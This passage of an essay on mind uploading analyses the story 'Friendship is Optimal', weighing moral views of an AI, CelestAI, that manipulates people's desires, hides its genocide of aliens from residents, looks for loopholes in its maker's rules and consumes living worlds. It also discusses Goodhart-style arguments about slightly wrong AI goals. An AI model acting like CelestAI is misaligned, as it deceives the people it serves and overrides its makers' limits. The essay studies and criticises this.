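Progress has been faster with the fruit fly. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a computer model with very simple cells, and the model correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly body controlled with the help of such a model.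 But all flies walk and groom. To upload a particular fly, the model would need to contain what that fly had learned.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many nerve cells as a fly's. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is over a million times larger. Better machines may make mapping a whole brain easier, but the map would still lack much of what the worm's map lacks.

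| What a seller might claim in 2026 | Could they honestly promise it? |
|---|---|
| "Your family can talk to an imitation of you" | Yes, if they call it an imitation and the family agrees |
| "We will preserve the structure of your brain" | Only as a likely result, since it depends on reaching you quickly |
| "We will store it for a century" | As an intention, with money set aside |
| "Someone will run your mind on a computer" | No |
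| "The upload will be conscious, and it will be you" | No |
| "You will be happy for ever" | No |

A dying person might still reasonably choose preservation. If it happens after death, they mainly risk money that their family could have used, and a small chance that it works may be worth that to them. A procedure that kills them also takes away their last weeks, which they could spend talking to the people they hope to see again.

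## Is it good for everyone, or only for those inside?

Consent can at most justify what a maker does to the person who consents. Most of the beings CelestAI harmed never consented. Some people turned down its offer and had to live with what followed, and the animals and aliens it killed never received one.

### Who pays for Equestria

People who refuse to upload lose their doctors, their customers and eventually nearly everyone they know. TV Tropes raises the question of what it was like to watch civilisation slowly collapse. The story offers only glimpses, which the site's page *Friendship is Optimal* lists. An enraged restaurant owner destroys a pony statue at an Equestria Experience center with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. Suicide bombers attack centers in Afghanistan and achieve nothing. *Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan writer, Defoloce,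 takes place after most people have gone. Its main character, Greg, is a former American soldier whom CelestAI recruits to reach people who have finally become willing to upload.

A nurse who uploads wrongs her patients no more than one who retires. But when CelestAI persuades nearly all the nurses to leave, it owes the patients some other form of care.

Shortly after the last human dies, CelestAI begins to consume the Earth and kills everything still living there. Some philosophers think that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, since so many starve or get eaten soon after birth. If they are right, the end of wild nature isn't purely a loss. But CelestAI also kills the animals that live well, such as contented elephants, and it doesn't try to upload any of them.

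The aliens probably suffer the greatest loss, and Hanna's definition of "human" determines which of them die. A species whose brains are enough like ours gets an afterlife. The six-limbed species does, although CelestAI admits that most people wouldn't call it human. A species with music, children and philosophers could fall outside the definition because its nerve cells are arranged in a ring. Brain structure is at best evidence of what matters, which is whether a creature can suffer and whether it cares about anything.

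A wider definition would have its own problems. In *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a morality that only satisfied preferences would fail when it had to deal with sadists, merely possible beings, and creatures that want only paperclips. But Hanna could have chosen to serve a few kinds of creature and leave all the others alone, instead of using them for parts. Parents don't have to feed their neighbours' children, but they still aren't entitled to take the neighbours' food.

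### How three moral views judge the ending

On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. By this standard the ending is enormously good, because billions of uploads and their companions enjoy themselves for hundreds of millions of years. Killing the aliens may even improve it. Someone who holds the total view should favour taking an inhabited planet apart whenever its matter could support more well-being as hardware than the planet would have contained, and with hardware as good as CelestAI's, it probably could.

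The same reasoning could justify destroying Equestria. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms. Pony worlds with libraries and coffee shops are presumably inefficient too. Someone who wanted only to maximize total pleasure would replace them with whatever program produced the most pleasure per unit of energy. In practice, most utilitarians support firm rules against killing, since people who think a massacre would be for the best are nearly always wrong. That reason is weaker for a machine that can calculate the consequences correctly.

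Other philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making more happy people. On the narrowest version of their view, the only people who count are those alive when Hanna switches on CelestAI. This includes about seven billion humans, most of whom gain a great deal. It leaves out nearly all the alien victims, because CelestAI's probes take so long to reach them that they weren't yet born when it was switched on. Leaving them out can't be right, since a bomb with a two-hundred-year timer is harmful even if nobody it will kill is alive today.

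A better version counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose. It includes the later aliens but leaves out the friends CelestAI creates, who would not exist otherwise. Suppose that seven billion people each gain 500 million years, and that CelestAI kills a civilisation of ten billion, each with fifty years left to live. The gain is 3.5 × 10¹⁸ years and the loss is 5 × 10¹¹, so CelestAI could destroy seven million such civilisations before the losses equalled the gain. But people's concerns change, and by the earlier estimate an endless afterlife is worth only about 1,000 years to the person starting it. At that value, destroying fourteen civilisations would cancel the gain. The answer therefore depends on a guess about how much a person's distant centuries are worth to them now, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to kill ten billion strangers.

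On a *rights-based view*, CelestAI may not kill some people to lengthen the lives of others, however large the gain. Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that powerful AI will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that it will fill the future with things we consider worthless. People often conflate the two. He imagines kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

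By this standard, what uploads do as ponies is nobody else's business, and the same is true of Lars's drinking. If CelestAI had kept to willing volunteers and empty star systems, people who found Equestria ridiculous would have had little right to stop it. Rights can be hard to apply on this scale. For example, it's unclear who owns a star whose only planet has bacteria that might produce a civilisation in two billion years, but a planet with cities on it clearly belongs to its inhabitants.

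| View | Who counts | Killing the aliens | The ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone who ever lives | Acceptable if their matter supports more well-being as hardware | Very good, but well below the maximum |
| Only those alive at the start | Mainly the humans of the time | Almost irrelevant | Very good |
| Those who would exist anyway | Humans and aliens, but not made friends | A loss to weigh against the uploads' gains | Depends on the numbers |
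| Rights-based | Everyone, without adding them up | Forbidden | Unjust, however happy the uploads are |

### If the residents found out

CelestAI gains very little from the killing. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If 1,000 of them have inhabited planets, CelestAI would give up one star in every 100 million by leaving those alone. If uploads' lives shortened in proportion, someone expecting to live 500 million years would lose five years. According to the tropes page, CelestAI isn't bothered by how slowly its probes travel, because it has plenty of resources to run Equestria in the meantime.

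Ada would probably want CelestAI to spare the aliens. Like most people, she cares about strangers as well as about her son, and one of her values may be that nobody should die for her benefit. Suppose this value has a weight of only 0.01. If her values count only when they are actually fulfilled, killing the aliens lowers her score by 0.01. Sparing them would shorten her life by one part in 100 million. If that lowers her score by the same fraction, killing them lowers it a million times as much. A CelestAI that counted fulfilment would therefore leave the aliens alone, even without a rule about rights. CelestAI kills them, which is further evidence that it judges by what residents believe.

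Ada's shard may be running on what is left of aliens in another galaxy. If so, their fate is part of her life in a way that the stranger's recovery wasn't part of Parfit's. Similarly, someone who learns that stolen money paid for her house has learned something about her own life, even if she never met the victims.

In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a happy city depends on the misery of one child. The citizens know about the child, and a few of them leave. Nobody tells the residents of Equestria about the harm done for them, and they have nowhere else to go. A woman who campaigned against genocide on Earth might live there contentedly, believing that every species in the galaxy was thriving, while CelestAI committed genocide for her sake. Hiding this would spare her feelings but would not protect any of those species. An honest maker would tell residents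 where the hardware came from and ask how much more they wanted. Many would probably be content with hardware built only from lifeless star systems.

### Why ponies?

CelestAI's goal also has an odd limit, which is that it must satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". In a running joke in the story, CelestAI keeps correcting its own statements to add the phrase. Let *W* be all the worlds it could build for someone, and *P* the ones that involve friendship and ponies. Since *P* is part of *W*, the best world in *P* can equal the best world in *W* but can't be better. So the limit can never help a person by their own values, and it may leave them worse off.

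The loss varies a great deal from person to person. Ada would have to play the cello with hooves or, if she became a unicorn, by magic. If she found this half as satisfying as playing with her hands, she would lose 0.05. A ballet dancer would lose much more, as would a deaf poet who composes in sign language or a priest who believes that God made human beings in his own image. A hermit would not mind the ponies if they left him alone, but he would object to the friendship. CelestAI can reduce these losses by changing what people want, as it does when it makes new arrivals find ponies attractive. The loss then disappears from their scores, even though the poet still doesn't have the hands she used to compose with.

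Discomfort at the idea of ponies isn't good evidence of harm. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even a successful future would shock people from our century, because it would be better. A medieval farmer might be horrified by a city where women vote and hardly anyone farms. But the aliens' deaths would be just as bad even if we got used to the idea of them.

The pony clause is the silliest part of Hanna's instructions and probably one of the least harmful, since most of what people value survives a change of body. The friendship clause may do some good. Without it, CelestAI might have found that it took fewer resources to keep each upload alone with a succession of pleasant feelings. The definition of "human" does far more damage, because Hanna didn't limit how much matter CelestAI could take from anything the definition excluded.

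### Does a slightly wrong goal lose everything?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of value unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He expected someone to call this bigoted, since a galaxy of strange beings might find great value in their own goals. He replied that he would welcome such beings, but that such a future is what we get if things go right. If things go wrong, he expected something dull and pointless.

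His reason was that human values have several parts, and losing just one can ruin the rest. Boredom is one, for the reason he gives in *Fun Theory*. Consciousness is another, since a future without it might be full of busy machines with nobody to enjoy anything.

Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument, known as *extremal Goodhart*, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Among the options people normally face, those that score well on a slightly wrong goal mostly score well on the right one too. A very powerful maker can search a far larger range of options, including extremely strange ones, where the two goals may be unrelated. The best option by the wrong goal would then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless.

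A simple model shows when a wrong goal is disastrous. Let *x* be the share of all matter that the maker turns into hardware for shards, and *y* = 1 − *x* the share it leaves for everything else people value. The maker cares only about *x*. How much harm this does depends on how the two shares combine to make a good future:

| Worth of the future | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
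| 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| √*x* + √*y* | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| *x* × *y* | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |

(The numbers are comparable only within a row.) In the first row, shards matter so much more than anything else that the maker's mistake does no harm. In the second, the maker improves the future until half of all matter is hardware, then makes it worse, ending 29% below the best. In the third, neither share is worth anything without the other, so the maker's final step destroys all the value. In the last two rows, a weaker maker with the same wrong goal would have done only good up to the halfway point. Which row is closest to the truth depends on what people value, and a general argument about powerful makers can't establish that.

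Carlsmith has similar doubts. He says the argument isn't airtight, and that someone would have to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He credits Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If small differences in values are fatal, these friends would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards, and most people would ruin it by one another's. You couldn't even trust yourself after reading a book that changed your outlook. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain why human differences are safe, and the explanation might apply to some machines too.

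These doubts seem reasonable, and Equestria supports them. CelestAI reads people's values from their brains, so it inherits them in great detail, and Equestria's residents keep consciousness, company and usually boredom. They lose much of their contact with the outside world, but saying that their future contains almost nothing of value would be an exaggeration. The aliens, however, lose everything because of a single error in a definition. A slightly wrong goal may therefore preserve most of what matters to the people it covers while preserving nothing for those it leaves out.

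Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, also from 2009, describes another near miss. An AI built to make people happy must obey 107 precautions, including never lying and never tampering with anyone's mind. It concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for them could, so it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, with a new companion for each. The protagonist, Stephen Grass, wakes up young and healthy beside a beautiful woman created five minutes earlier, and learns that he won't see his wife for decades. The AI knows exactly what people would have wanted it to do, but nobody programmed it to care. One precaution makes it die once 90% of humanity wants it dead, which happens almost at once, but everything it has done stays in place.

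Iceman's post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* reports that the language model GPT-4 gave a pretty good answer when asked what people want. That counts against the idea that an AI that studies smiling faces would learn only to make people smile. It is less reassuring about Stephen's AI or CelestAI, since both understand people very well.

### Better than what?

So many readers thought Stephen's new world was good enough, or a huge improvement, that Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Those readers were presumably comparing it with a world in which everyone grows old and dies, while Stephen compared it with his marriage.

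Readers of Iceman's story also compare its ending with different things. One wrote that CelestAI "would be a relatively good outcome as possibilities go", and doubted that the most likely outcome of building powerful AI would be as good. Another would choose Equestria over the present world but didn't think it was the best possible world. The typical reader described in Gwern's *MLP*, who expected a hell, also compared it with the present world. The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* presents the story as the result of getting only "the tiniest, most minuscule bit" wrong. Its writer calls the humans lucky only by comparison with other attempts to build a god.

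Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about life in a shard, because people also disagree about how dangerous the alternative is. On a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best future we could attain is 1, Equestria has some value *c*. If turning Equestria down gives a chance *q* of the best future and otherwise leads to extinction, accepting is better when *c* is greater than *q*. Suppose two readers agree that *c* is 0.4, but one thinks *q* is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.8. The first will be relieved to get Equestria, and the second will see it as a terrible waste.

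Baselines don't explain everything, though. Someone who believes that uploading kills people will put *c* close to 0, and someone who thinks mass killing is never acceptable won't want to give the ending a score at all. The baselines above also compare outcomes for humans, and the comparison looks very different to an alien who fails Hanna's test:

| Equestria compared with | For a human who survives uploading | For the alien |
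|---|---|---|
| The present world continuing | Probably much better | Much worse |
| Human extinction without a powerful AI | Much better | Much worse, because extinct humans send no probes |
| The AI with the smile plague | Much better | Perhaps no different, if that AI would also have spread |
| The best attainable future | Worse, though people dispute by how much | Much worse |

The tropes page mentions hints that Hanna mostly foresaw what CelestAI would do, and chose it as the best result available before someone built something worse. If she was right about the danger, she may have chosen well for humanity. But she was already writing rules about consent and coercion, and she could have added one against taking inhabited planets apart. CelestAI would have looked for loopholes in it, as it did with the others, but even a flawed rule would probably have saved some of the aliens.
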